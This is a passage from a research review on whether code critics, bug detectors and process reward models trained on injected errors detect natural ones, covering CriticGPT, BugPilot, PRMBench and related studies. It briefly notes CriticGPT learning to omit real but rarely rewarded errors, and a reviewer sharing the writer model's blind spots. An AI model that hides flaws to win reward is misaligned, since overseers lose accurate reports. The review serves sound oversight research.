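A test can remove some of these differences by using the same source material. *OptArgus* (2026) takes this approach to test a system that checks how language models translate optimisation problems into mathematics and code. Its three test sets cover correct formulations, injected errors and natural errors, and the natural set draws on the same 484 problems as the correct one. Experts judge each model's whole formulation instead of relying on the final number.

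## Do critics trained on inserted bugs find the bugs models write?

Researchers who train bug detectors noticed the gap between injected and natural errors early. Their detectors often scored above 90% on programs with injected bugs, but on real software repositories fewer than 10% of the warnings pointed to a bug. He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, looked for the cause in three kinds of Python bug:

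- variable misuse (a condition tests the x coordinate where it should test y);
- wrong operator ("less than" instead of "less than or equal to");
- swapped arguments (a function receives width and height in the wrong order).

Researchers trained CuBERT, a language model for code, on equal numbers of correct functions and functions with one injected variable misuse. It was nearly perfect on a similar test set with 336 functions of each kind. When they replaced the injected bugs with 336 real ones from GitHub, recall (the share of bugs it found) fell by 56%, while precision (the share of its warnings that were right) fell by only 7%. They then added about 61,000 correct functions to reflect how rare bugs are in practice, and precision dropped to 3%.

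As with the flawed peer reviews, precision is therefore low mostly because bugs are rare. Another of their detectors, also trained only on injected bugs, had a precision of 3.4% on the realistic mix, but its error rates imply that it would reach 87% on equal numbers of buggy and correct functions.

The fall in recall is better evidence that real bugs differ from injected ones. Missing error types can't explain it, because He and colleagues found the real bugs by searching each repository's history for changes that match the injector's rules. The injector could therefore have produced any of them. But it selected its targets at random, whereas a developer's mistake only enters the repository if the developer overlooks it. The real bugs may be subtler, or the detector may have learned to recognize traces of the injection process, and the test doesn't show which.

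### Injected bugs first, real bugs second

He et al. had too few real bugs to train a detector from scratch, so they trained it in two phases. For each kind of bug, the first phase used about 150,000 correct functions and a copy of each with an injected bug. An extra term in the loss pushed the detector's internal representations of the two versions apart. The second phase used 469 to 872 real bugs mixed with at least 73,000 correct functions.

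With so many correct functions, easy examples could dominate the training. The loss for classifying a function therefore had an additional factor:

L = −(1 − p)² log p,

where p is the probability that the detector assigns to the right label. Without the factor, a function with p = 0.95 would contribute 0.05 to the loss and one with p = 0.30 would contribute 1.20. With it, the contributions are about 0.0001 and 0.59, so the easy function hardly counts.

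The table shows precision and recall, in percent, on real bugs among a realistic number of correct functions.

| Training data | Variable misuse | Wrong operator | Swapped arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected bugs only | 3.4 / 35.4 | 9.7 / 49.1 | 1.3 / 39.8 |
| Real bugs only | 0 / 0 | 47.7 / 25.9 | 0 / 0 |
| Both, mixed in one phase | 5.7 / 24.1 | 13.0 / 41.6 | 2.0 / 32.9 |
| Injected bugs, then rare injected bugs | 35.6 / 6.3 | 26.9 / 5.9 | 44.2 / 7.7 |
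| Injected bugs, then rare real bugs | 64.8 / 13.7 | 52.3 / 44.0 | 73.7 / 5.7 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the second phase used injected or real bugs. For wrong operators, real bugs doubled the precision and raised recall from 5.9% to 44.0%. For variable misuse, they roughly doubled both. For swapped arguments, the gain is doubtful. The detector trained on real bugs found 14 of 246 bugs in 19 warnings, while the other found 19 in 43 warnings. Across all warning thresholds, two-phase training also had no clear advantage over training on injected bugs alone for these bugs.

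Training on injected bugs before real ones still helped. Without the injected bugs, the detector found no variable misuses or swapped arguments. Mixing injected and real bugs in one training phase worked poorly, probably because the injected bugs vastly outnumbered the real ones.

Training a detector on real bugs can also unintentionally teach it to flag code-quality issues. Jingxuan He and colleagues ran their final detectors on other repositories and inspected 100 warnings for each kind of bug. Of the warnings about operators, 6 were bugs, 14 were false alarms and 80 concerned code quality, mostly an unconventional way of comparing values. Developers often correct such comparisons, so the corrections had entered the training data as "real bugs".

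### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained a critic called CriticGPT from a GPT-4 model. Most of the training data came from ChatGPT's answers to programming questions, after contractors had inserted bugs into them. Each contractor followed three steps:

1. Edit the answer so that it contains a subtle bug, and describe the bug as if in a code review.
2. Run an existing critic on the edited code three times, and check that at least one of the critiques misses the bug.
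3. Rank three model-written critiques of the code together with the description from step 1.

McAleese and colleagues then trained a reward model to predict the rankings, and used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. They did not strictly enforce the second step, the check against a critic, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They updated that critic twice, which meant that many of the bugs had to get past an early version of CriticGPT.

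A bug that passes such a check is hard for a particular model, but not necessarily natural. *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to alter the statements that contribute least to a detector's internal representation of the code. This raised the rate of missed bugs by up to 40.5% compared with other injectors. In one published example, the altered function always returns null, an empty value, instead of the collection it should build. The detector missed it, though a human reviewer would probably notice it quickly.

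CriticGPT's reward model compares critiques of the same edited code, rather than using the edited code as the dispreferred answer. Traces of editing in the code therefore can't by themselves distinguish the better critique. But the critic could still learn to comment on whatever looks edited, because a critique that quotes the edited line is more likely to be preferred.

McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise edited code, and their results provide some evidence against this. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. In those cases, the critics probably weren't using the same traces as the classifier, though they could have used others.

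### Results on natural bugs

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on natural bugs, using ChatGPT answers that a person had rated poorly because of a clear problem. Contractors compared critiques of each answer without knowing who or what wrote them. They preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human's in 62.8% of comparisons and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. The published interval for the first figure, 60.5% to 65.1%, has a confidence level of only 69%. A 95% interval would run from about 58% to 67%, which is still entirely above 50%.

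On inserted bugs, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The lead was smaller on natural bugs. People find these bugs easier, so the human critiques may have been better even if CriticGPT did no worse. The comparison with ChatGPT doesn't depend on the quality of human critiques, so it is better evidence that CriticGPT's training helped on natural bugs.

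ChatGPT had received more training than CriticGPT, so McAleese and colleagues also compared CriticGPT with a version of ChatGPT trained at a similar scale. CriticGPT caught more of the natural bugs and made fewer false claims. This comparison shows that critique data works better than general chat data for training a critic, but it doesn't show that the bugs have to be inserted.

CriticGPT also found problems outside programming. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which contained no code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer along with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't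 directly comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had already flagged. Some contractors may also have rated answers more harshly because the critique sounded confident.

### Why inserted bugs helped

McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on critiques of unedited code. These critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. GPT-4 judged this comparison, and the results were poor enough that McAleese and colleagues did not report a human evaluation.

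They suspect the difference lies in the quality of the rankings. When contractors compare critiques of unedited code, they may not know whether it contains a serious bug or whether an obscure complaint is justified. They may prefer the critique with the better style, or overlook a problem that every critique misses. When a bug has been inserted, they know at least one thing a good critique must mention. Contractors agreed with each other much more often about which critique was better when they had a description of an inserted bug than when they compared critiques of ordinary answers with low ratings.

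Suppose two contractors each pick the better critique with probability q, independently. They agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If q rises from 0.6 to 0.8, they agree 68% of the time instead of 52%, and the share of wrong labels falls from 40% to 20%. A reward model trained on the more accurate rankings gets a much clearer signal, even if the bugs are unlike those a model would write.

This explanation concerns the labels and doesn't require inserted bugs to resemble natural ones. A natural bug that someone has already found and described would provide the same kind of reference. The natural test set contains such bugs, but McAleese and colleagues report no critic trained mainly on them, so their experiment doesn't separate the benefit of inserting a bug from the benefit of knowing where one is. Removing the edited code may also have left the critic with much less training data, since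 most of the data came from that code.

Insertion is still the easier way to get a described bug for every answer, since many ordinary answers contain no serious bug.

### What CriticGPT learned to leave out

The inserted bugs were more severe than the natural ones and had a different mix of error types. McAleese and colleagues found that, after reinforcement learning, CriticGPT omitted many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. The reward probably encouraged this, because a comment about a rare type of error seldom matches the inserted bug, and a contractor may count it as a quibble. The critic can avoid that penalty by omitting such errors, even when they are real.

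On natural bugs, this version of CriticGPT could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues attribute this partly to its more cautious critiques and partly to its smaller training budget. They compensated with a search procedure, which they also used for the main results above. It forces the critic to begin another comment, samples four continuations and keeps the two with the highest reward. After four rounds, it has 28 candidate critiques and selects the one with the highest value of

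reward + λ × number of quoted passages.

A larger λ favours critiques that cover more points. Suppose one critique has a reward of 1.0 and quotes two passages, while another has a reward of 0.7 and quotes four. With λ = 0.1 the first scores higher, 1.2 to 1.1, and with λ = 0.2 the second does, 1.5 to 1.4. The longer critique is more likely to mention a rare kind of bug, but also more likely to contain a false claim. Even with the search, CriticGPT invented problems and raised quibbles more often than human reviewers did.

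A harder experiment used problems like those in programming contests, where test cases determine whether a solution is correct. McAleese and colleagues sampled many ChatGPT solutions to difficult problems and paired one that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code. Critiques of both solutions improved their choices slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

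These bugs occurred naturally and weren't limited to ones a human had already spotted, so the result is a reason for caution about how far CriticGPT's success extends. McAleese and colleagues suggest that an unfair split of compute caused the result, since they sampled many solutions to find a correct one but only one critique for each. They also used an early critic without the search procedure, so the final CriticGPT might have done better.

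### Bugs that models insert

McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the inserted bugs differ considerably from the errors language models make, and they suggest training a model to insert subtler and more typical bugs. Simply asking a model for a bug often isn't enough. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) describes an existing benchmark in which some bugs written by GPT-4 are obvious from the text alone. One has the comment "Here is the bug", and another sets a variable called unclosedString to "bug introduction". A critic could find these without understanding the program. To avoid such bugs, that paper trains the injector on typical human mistakes.

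In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), a model alternates between inserting bugs and repairing them. With a plain prompt, its bugs degenerated into superficial one-line changes that taught it little about repair. *SWE-growth* (2026) also trains an injector together with a repair agent. A repair agent receives a bug report and must fix the code, while a critic has to notice the bug itself, so results from these systems are only indirect evidence about critics.

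Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), in *BugPilot*, compared deliberate bugs with accidental ones. They gave an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 access to real software projects under two different instructions:

- In BugInstruct, the agent had to insert a subtle bug that breaks at least one existing test.
- In FeatAdd, it had to add a new feature without breaking anything. If an existing test then failed, Sonwane and colleagues recorded the result as a bug.

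BugInstruct produces what this report calls injected errors, and FeatAdd produces natural ones. Sonwane and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 repair bugs of both kinds and used its successful repairs to train Qwen3-32B, a smaller model. They first trained it on 5,600 repairs from two existing collections and then on 1,200 more from one of four sources. The table shows the share of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified that it solved, averaged over three runs.

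| Additional training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| BugInstruct (deliberate bugs) | 49.9% |
| SWE-smith (mostly rule-based or model-written bugs) | 50.5% |
| R2E-Gym (bugs from reversing human edits) | 50.7% |
| FeatAdd (accidental bugs) | 51.9% |

Training on accidental bugs raised the score by 2 points, or about ten problems, while training on deliberate ones did not raise it. With a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, the same kind of training on accidental bugs lowered the score from 41.1% to 40.4%. The advantage of accidental bugs is therefore small and may depend on the model.

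The two kinds of bug differ in more than intention. The average FeatAdd change is ten times as long as the average BugInstruct change and touches about three times as many files. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 41.4% of the FeatAdd bugs and 54.6% of the BugInstruct bugs. FeatAdd's mix of bug types was also more even and closer to that in real repositories. Most BugInstruct bugs involved stale stored data or objects shared by mistake, but the instructions had suggested several bugs of this sort, so a broader prompt might have produced a more varied mix.

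Accidental bugs can also be mislabelled, because a failed test doesn't prove that the code is wrong. In one published FeatAdd example, the test failed because the colour contrast of a display style had improved and no longer matched the recorded value. In another, the agent had added a new category of data to a program, and the test failed because the category was not on the test's list. A repair agent can still practise on these cases, but a critic trained to call them bugs would learn to flag correct code.

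### Natural bugs in newer tests

A reviewer can do worse on natural bugs than on injected ones even without training on injected bugs. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) prompted five language models to review code changes. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached an F1 of 0.847 on injected bugs and 0.066 on changes from real repositories. The researchers trained none of the models, so a pattern learned from the study's injected bugs can't explain the gap.

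Much of the gap between the model's scores on injected and real bugs probably comes from the test. The median change was 5 lines long in the injected set and 117 in the real one. A program also labelled the real set, marking whatever a bug fix changed as the location of a bug, although a fix may include formatting and other unrelated edits. On another benchmark of real changes, where the reference was review comments selected by people, the same model reached an F1 of 0.364, which is still far below its score on injected bugs but more than five times its score on the automatically labelled set.

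How people found the natural bugs also matters. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on bugs that developers had confirmed and fixed. The best agent, based on Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before accepting a change and 64.2% of those that people found only later. CriticGPT's main test on natural bugs used ones that a person had already caught, so it may overstate how many overlooked bugs a critic would find.

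Agents have nevertheless become much better reviewers in the past few months. Across both groups of bugs, the best agent included the known bug among its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6, which was released five months earlier. Yang and colleagues did not measure how many of the agents' other comments were wrong. The bugs come from software projects with changes dating back to 2015, so human developers wrote many of them.

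OpenAI's later code reviewer gives a more direct comparison between human-written and model-written code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that CriticGPT influenced the design but was not suitable for practical use. The new reviewer can read the whole project and run code. Trębacz and colleagues do not say whether its training included inserted bugs, so its performance isn't evidence for or against training on them.

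The reviewer found a larger share of the known problems in human-written code than in code by Codex, OpenAI's programming model, at every computing budget tested. In everyday use, 53% of its comments on human-written changes led the author to alter the code, compared with 46% for changes written entirely by Codex. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, but they are watching the difference because the reviewer and the code writer are the same underlying model, so a misunderstanding that leads it to write a bug could also lead it to accept the bug in review.

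## Do models trained on injected reasoning errors recognise natural ones?

Small language models trained on injected reasoning errors caught most new errors of the same kind but usually missed natural ones, in an experiment Wu and colleagues published in December 2025. They wanted models to correct their own mistakes without reinforcement learning, which is expensive. The idea of injecting errors came partly from self-driving cars. A program trained only on perfect driving drifted onto the lane boundary, and its developers fixed this by artificially shifting the camera view during training so that the program practised steering back.

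### Training models to catch their own mistakes

Wu and colleagues trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-Math, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2) to multiply two four-digit numbers and to solve 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. For each task, they trained one version of each model on correct worked solutions only, and another on a mixture in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four injected errors.

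Each injected error replaced a correct step with three new ones. In the solution to 1234 × 5678, for example, the passage might be:

1. an injected error, "Add 9872 + 86380 to get 106252";
2. a recognition, "Ah! I made a mistake";
3. the original step, with the correct sum of 96252.

The loss covered only the recognition and the correction, so the model practised noticing and repairing errors without learning to write them.

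Wu and colleagues studied the multiplication mistakes of trained models and wrote six rules for injecting errors that imitate them. Half of the errors injected into additions were wrong carries. The other rules changed one or two digits or shifted the result by a small amount. In Sudoku, half of the injected moves broke the rules of the puzzle, and the other half filled a cell that still had several possible numbers, which counts as an error even if the guess is correct.

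For the test, the researchers cut off each faulty solution just after its first error and had the second version of the model continue it. They counted the error as recognised if the next step stated that there was a mistake, and as corrected if the step after that was right. The natural errors came from the first version, which was trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Injected errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
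|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Qwen still recognised most natural errors in multiplication, but the share it corrected fell from 99% to 40%. Wu and colleagues write that when a model recognised an error without correcting it, it almost always announced a mistake and then wrote the same wrong number again. However, they also report that Qwen repeated the original error in 25% of the cases it failed to correct, which is about 15% of all natural errors. It recognised but did not correct 38% of all natural errors, so it must often have written a different wrong number.

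The training did little to improve the models' final answers. Accuracy rose by less than 5 points in multiplication. In Sudoku, it rose by about 10 points for Qwen and Llama and not at all for Gemma. Wu and colleagues added Sudoku because checking a move is much easier than finding one, so difficulty in checking steps can't fully explain the low recognition rate there. They did not count false alarms, which makes the near-perfect recognition rates on injected errors harder to interpret.

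### Why covering the errors was not enough

In multiplication, the injector could reproduce nearly all the natural errors tested. Wu and colleagues took 100 solutions with a natural error from each model, cut each one off just before the error and drew 10,000 injected steps at that point. At least one injected step exactly matched the natural error for 95.3% of Qwen's errors, 99.0% of Gemma's and 96.0% of Llama's.

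This is a lenient standard, because an error the injector writes once in 3,000 attempts would usually pass. By a stricter measure, the injector gave the exact natural error a probability above 15% in 70% of Qwen's cases and 30% of Gemma's. Qwen's recognition rate fell less than Gemma's, which suggests a closer match helps, although Qwen was also better at arithmetic. Wu and colleagues did not measure coverage for Sudoku, where Qwen's recognition rate fell most. Errors the injector rarely or never produced may explain part of that drop.

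They attribute the failure to context. The coverage test includes only steps where a model went wrong, but the injector put the training errors at random steps, most of which Qwen could do. Qwen solved 92% of the multiplication problems after training on correct solutions. Each solution has seven calculation steps, so if all are equally hard, Qwen gets about 1.2% of steps wrong. Only about one injected error in 80 would then fall on a step that Qwen would have got wrong.

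In all the other cases, the model can find the error because it is improbable. If the model would have written 96252, then 106252 stands out. But when the model itself tends to misplace the carry in an addition, the wrong total is what it would have written, so the error doesn't stand out. This would also explain why Qwen sometimes repeated an error it had just announced.

The explanation fits Llama less well. Llama solved only 2% of the multiplication problems, which by the same calculation means it got about 43% of the steps wrong. Many injected errors must have fallen on steps it could not do, yet its results on injected and natural errors still differed by more than 40 points. Llama may have been so weak at arithmetic that it could detect only obvious errors.

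All of these models judged continuations of their own reasoning, so the result applies to separate verifiers only by analogy. A separate verifier did not write the step it judges, and it may come from a different model with different weaknesses. The analogy is closest for a verifier built from the policy, since it may share the policy's weaknesses.

### The same error in someone else's message

A model may also overlook an error simply because the error stands in its own answer. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured this by giving models the same error in two places. In one condition, the error was part of the user's message. In the other, it was the beginning of the model's own answer, which the model then continued. Tsui defines the blind spot as

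B = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message),

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model still reached the right final answer. The table gives the average accuracy of 14 models without special training in long reasoning.

| Questions | Source of the errors | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
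| Trivial ones, such as 1 + 1 | Simple rules | 91.0% | 49.9% |
| GSM8K | GPT-4.1, told to insert a mistake | 88.1% | 18.3% |
| PRM800K | Natural errors by another model | 62.0% | 20.0% |

The average blind spot was 64.5%. The models had the knowledge to correct many of the errors that they did not correct in their own answers. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Fine-tuning one model on 5,306 examples of reasoning, many of which contained corrections, reduced it by 76.0%. Reasoning models, whose training includes many such corrections, had a small blind spot or none.

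This effect can't explain the drop that Wu and colleagues found, because they placed both injected and natural errors in the model's own solution. Their models recognised up to 100% of the injected errors, so training had apparently removed most of the blind spot for those, but the models still missed natural errors.

Tsui also tested three models on their own natural errors from ProcessBench, presented as the user's. The next table compares these results with those for PRM800K errors, which were also in the user's message. The table includes the models' own errors only on GSM8K and MATH, to keep the difficulty roughly similar.

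| Model | Another model's natural errors | The model's own natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 65.8% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.6% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.1% | 12.4% |

Both columns contain natural errors, so injection doesn't explain the difference between them. The difference suggests that models are particularly bad at correcting their own errors, even when those errors appear to come from someone else. But the comparison exaggerates this, because the models' own errors come from problems they had already got wrong, and the score requires them to reach the right answer, which is harder than noticing a wrong step. The last column also covers only 64 to 105 errors per model. Tsui treats the results on natural errors as a lower bound and cautions that the 64.5% does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use.

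A separate verifier doesn't have the blind spot, because the solution it judges reaches it as someone else's text.

### Three benchmarks for step-level errors

Most PRMs are separate verifiers, and researchers have tested several of them on both injected and natural errors. The largest of the three benchmarks compared here uses injected errors. For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them to contain one of eight kinds of fault:

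- redundant steps;
- circular reasoning;
- false statements;
- steps that contradict each other;
- rules borrowed from a field where they don't apply;
- false claims made with great confidence;
- missing conditions;
- subtly altered statements that still look correct.

A ninth group contains 165 correct alternative solutions, which test for false alarms. Song and colleagues checked 10% of the cases by hand and found that over 92% of the edits were correct and reasonable.

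One of their published examples shows two familiar weaknesses of injected errors. The problem asks for a product of four terms with cosines, and the edited solution unnecessarily uses a formula for the sum of two sines. The benchmark labels steps 8 to 15 as wrong, but the formula in step 9 is a true identity, the first false calculation is in step 12, and step 15 gives the correct answer of 1/8. A PRM that accepts step 9 therefore loses points for a correct judgement. The solution also reveals that it contains a mistake, because it ends with the sentence "Therefore, the mistake didn't change the value of x".

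ProcessBench, a set of model-written solutions compiled by Zheng and colleagues, contains only natural errors. Its annotators had doctoral-level expertise and could consult a reference solution. Three annotators checked each solution, and up to two more checked it if the first three disagreed. The benchmark includes only solutions for which three annotators gave the same answer.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with natural errors. It contains solutions to 80 recent competition problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the problems are open-ended, so checking a final answer can't establish whether a solution is correct. Annotators spent over 500 hours labelling the steps.

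| | PRMBench | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 6,216 cases | 3,400 solutions | 200 solutions |
| Errors | Injected by GPT-4o | Natural, from 12 open models | Natural, from three leading models of 2025 |
| Problems | Competition problems from MATH | Grade school to olympiad | Olympiad and university competitions |
| Task | Judge every step | Find the first error or accept the solution | Both |

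PRMBench and ProcessBench scores are not on the same scale. PRMBench uses a weighted sum of two F1 scores, one for recognising correct steps and one for wrong steps. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes this sum as a simple average. On average, 2.1 of the 13.4 steps in a PRMBench solution are wrong, so a PRM that accepted every step would score 0.91 for correct steps and 0 for wrong ones, or about 46 out of 100 when averaged. The same PRM would score 0 on ProcessBench. Hard2Verify uses the same formula as ProcessBench for finding the first error.

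Errors also tend to come later in PRMBench than in ProcessBench. The first error in PRMBench is at step 7.8 on average, whereas many errors in ProcessBench occur within the first few steps. Song and colleagues found that some PRMs, including Math-Shepherd-7B, detect late errors better than early ones. The later errors would make PRMBench easier for these models, whether or not the errors are natural.

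### Do the rankings agree?

The table lists the PRMs that appear in at least two of these studies. The figures for Hard2Verify are for finding the first error.

| PRM | PRMBench (injected) | ProcessBench (natural) | Hard2Verify (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 68.2 | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.5 | – | 32.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 65.1 | 42.1 | 8.4 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 61.1 | 36.4 | 7.5 |
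| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 54.4 | 28.4 | – |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 54.2 | 26.6 | – |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 47.0 | 31.5 | – |

PRMs rank in largely the same order on injected and natural errors. Six PRMs have scores on both PRMBench, which uses injected errors, and ProcessBench, which uses natural ones, and 13 of the 15 pairs are in the same order on both. The two exceptions pair Math-Shepherd-7B with the two RLHFlow models. It ranks last on PRMBench but above both of them on ProcessBench. The four PRMs with scores on Hard2Verify also keep their PRMBench order.

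The agreement is less secure than it looks. The seven PRMs come from only four families, and models from the same family probably resemble each other in training. Song and colleagues also report two scores for Skywork-PRM-7B, 65.1 in their main results and 36.2 in an analysis of bias, and don't explain the difference. A different threshold for counting a step as correct might explain it, since the model accepted only 30.1% of the correct steps in the bias analysis. With the lower score, Skywork-PRM-7B would fall to last place on PRMBench, and only 9 of the 15 pairs would agree with ProcessBench.

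Models with similar scores on injected errors can also differ widely on natural ones. Skywork-PRM-7B trails Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B by 0.4 points on PRMBench and by 24 on Hard2Verify. The same can happen between a PRM and a general language model that is only prompted. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, scored slightly below Skywork-PRM-7B on PRMBench (63.6) but almost 30 points above it on ProcessBench (71.5). Part of that lead may arise because Zheng and colleagues took a vote over eight QwQ attempts.

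Researchers also have to check what a PRM was trained on. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* excludes every model trained on PRM800K from its PRMBench results because the benchmark's correct solutions come from that dataset. But training on PRM800K doesn't guarantee a high score. Llemma-PRM800k-7B, whose name suggests it was trained on that dataset, scored only 52.0.

The rankings do not show whether training on injected errors transfers to natural ones. Math-Shepherd-7B and the RLHFlow models were trained on natural solutions, so they cannot have learned the traces an injector leaves. A PRM trained on GPT-4o's edits might rank much higher on PRMBench than on ProcessBench. The more relevant result is still Chi and Wang's, in which training on injected logic errors raised a model's ProcessBench score from 4.1 to 19.2.

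Song and colleagues also found almost no rank correlation (−0.05) between seven PRMs' PRMBench scores and how well they picked the best of eight answers. They conclude that PRMs which choose good final answers may still miss faulty steps. But the PRMs picked a correct answer in 72.7% to 75.1% of cases, a range so narrow that chance could easily have decided their ranking.

### The effect of harder problems

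ProcessBench and Hard2Verify both consist of natural errors, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on the first and 37.3 on the second. Harder problems and solutions from stronger models can therefore halve a PRM's score, even without a change from injected to natural errors.

Strong general models did better on the harder problems. GPT-5 had the highest score for finding the first error (69.7) among the 29 models that Pandit and colleagues tested in 2025, though it had written some of the solutions itself. The weaker verifiers failed mainly because they marked nearly every step as correct.

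Song and colleagues found the same bias on injected errors. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B accepted 95.0% of the correct steps in PRMBench but caught only 13.0% of the wrong ones. ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% and caught 21.2%.

Detection rates on injected and natural errors can be compared more directly for one PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Pandit and colleagues report that its accuracies on correct and wrong steps have an arithmetic mean of 57.6% and a harmonic mean of 42.4%. If it erred towards accepting steps, as weak verifiers generally did, these means imply that it accepted 87% of the correct steps and caught 28% of the wrong ones. The corresponding figures from Agrawal and colleagues for Qwen-PRM-7B, apparently the same model, were 95.4% and 30.7% on PRMBench.

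This PRM was therefore about as poor at catching GPT-4o's edits to competition solutions as it was at catching the natural errors of leading models on olympiad problems. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, because the two benchmarks label errors differently. PRMBench counts redundant steps as wrong, although PRMs trained to judge correctness are unlikely to reject them, while Hard2Verify counts every step that builds on an earlier mistake as wrong. Still, the result is a counterexample to the assumption that injected errors are always easier to find than natural ones.

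Progress in recognising natural errors still seems to depend on large amounts of step-level training data. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a model trained with a new method beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM on the MATH part of ProcessBench, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM remained the strongest overall, which the paper attributes to its additional step-level supervision. A PRM trained on automatically estimated labels scored very low in the same comparison.

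## Do injected errors improve the reward used to choose and train answers?

Training on injected errors has helped reward models choose better solutions to mathematics problems, but it did not help one reward model choose more accurate image captions. There is less evidence that policies learn more from these reward models. Choosing among a policy's N answers to a prompt is harder than telling an answer from its edited copy, because the N answers can differ in many ways at once, while the two answers in a training pair share nearly all their text. Chi and Wang's PRM still improved best-of-8 selection.

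### Better selection without a better policy

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy and a reward model together. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from examples of good behaviour, here solutions by experts. Their reward model is a classifier that estimates how likely a solution is to belong to the good set rather than the bad one:

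- The good set contains the expert solutions and those of the policy's solutions that reach the same final answer.
- The bad set contains the policy's other solutions and expert solutions into which a program has put an error.

For GSM8K, the program flips an arithmetic sign, shifts a number slightly or swaps the final answer with an earlier number. Flipping a sign in the middle of a solution leaves the later steps and the final answer unchanged, so a check of the final answer would miss the error. The altered solutions also keep the expert's style, so the reward model does not learn to score a solution highly for that style alone.

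The table shows what the injected errors contributed when both the policy and the reward model were built on Qwen2.5-3B. Fanconi and colleagues don't make clear whether each kind of error was added to the ones above it or tested separately.

| Training data for the reward model | Policy's accuracy | Reranking gain | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert solutions good, all policy solutions bad | 31% | 4 points | 62% | 8% |
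| Policy solutions sorted by final answer | 56% | 8 points | 77% | 22% |
| The same, with shifted numbers | 58% | 10 points | 78% | 34% |
| The same, with swapped numbers | 56% | 15 points | 84% | 27% |
| The same, with flipped signs | 56% | 18 points | 85% | 31% |

The policy's accuracy is the share of problems it solves with a single answer. The reranking gain is how much accuracy rises when the reward model picks one of 16 answers, compared with picking one at random. AUROC (also called AUC) is here the chance that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one. Calibration error is the average gap between the reward model's predicted probability that answers are correct and the share that are correct. If it gives a group of answers a 90% chance of being correct and only 60% are, the gap for that group is 30 percentage points.

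Injected errors more than doubled the reranking gain, from 8 to 18 points. The correlation between reward and solution format also fell from 0.28 to 0.11, which suggests that the reward model relied less on style. But the policy's accuracy stayed at about 56%. Its one large improvement, from 31% to 56%, came from sorting the policy's own solutions by their final answers, which gave the reward model natural, on-policy errors.

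Poor calibration probably doesn't explain why the policy failed to improve. Selection depends only on the order of the scores. The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, also compares each answer with others to the same problem. It calculates an answer's advantage as

A = (r − μ) / σ,

where r is the answer's average reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the group. Adding a constant to every reward would leave A unchanged. Calibration would matter more to a developer who wanted to accept every answer above a fixed score.

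The policy had room to improve. With flipped signs, selection from 16 answers reached about 74%, so the policy must have produced a correct answer to at least that share of the problems. The gap may exist because Fanconi and colleagues gave more weight to the end of a solution when selecting answers, but averaged the reward over all tokens when training.

### Edited captions and curated pairs

Li and colleagues' one-layer reward model was more accurate when trained on pairs with edited captions than on the same number of pairs from the curated dataset RLAIF-V. The table breaks down its percent accuracy with 15,000 pairs of each kind and the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. The five-category column covers correctness, general preference, knowledge, mathematics and coding in Multimodal RewardBench. The other columns come from VL-RewardBench, which shares some examples with RLAIF-V.

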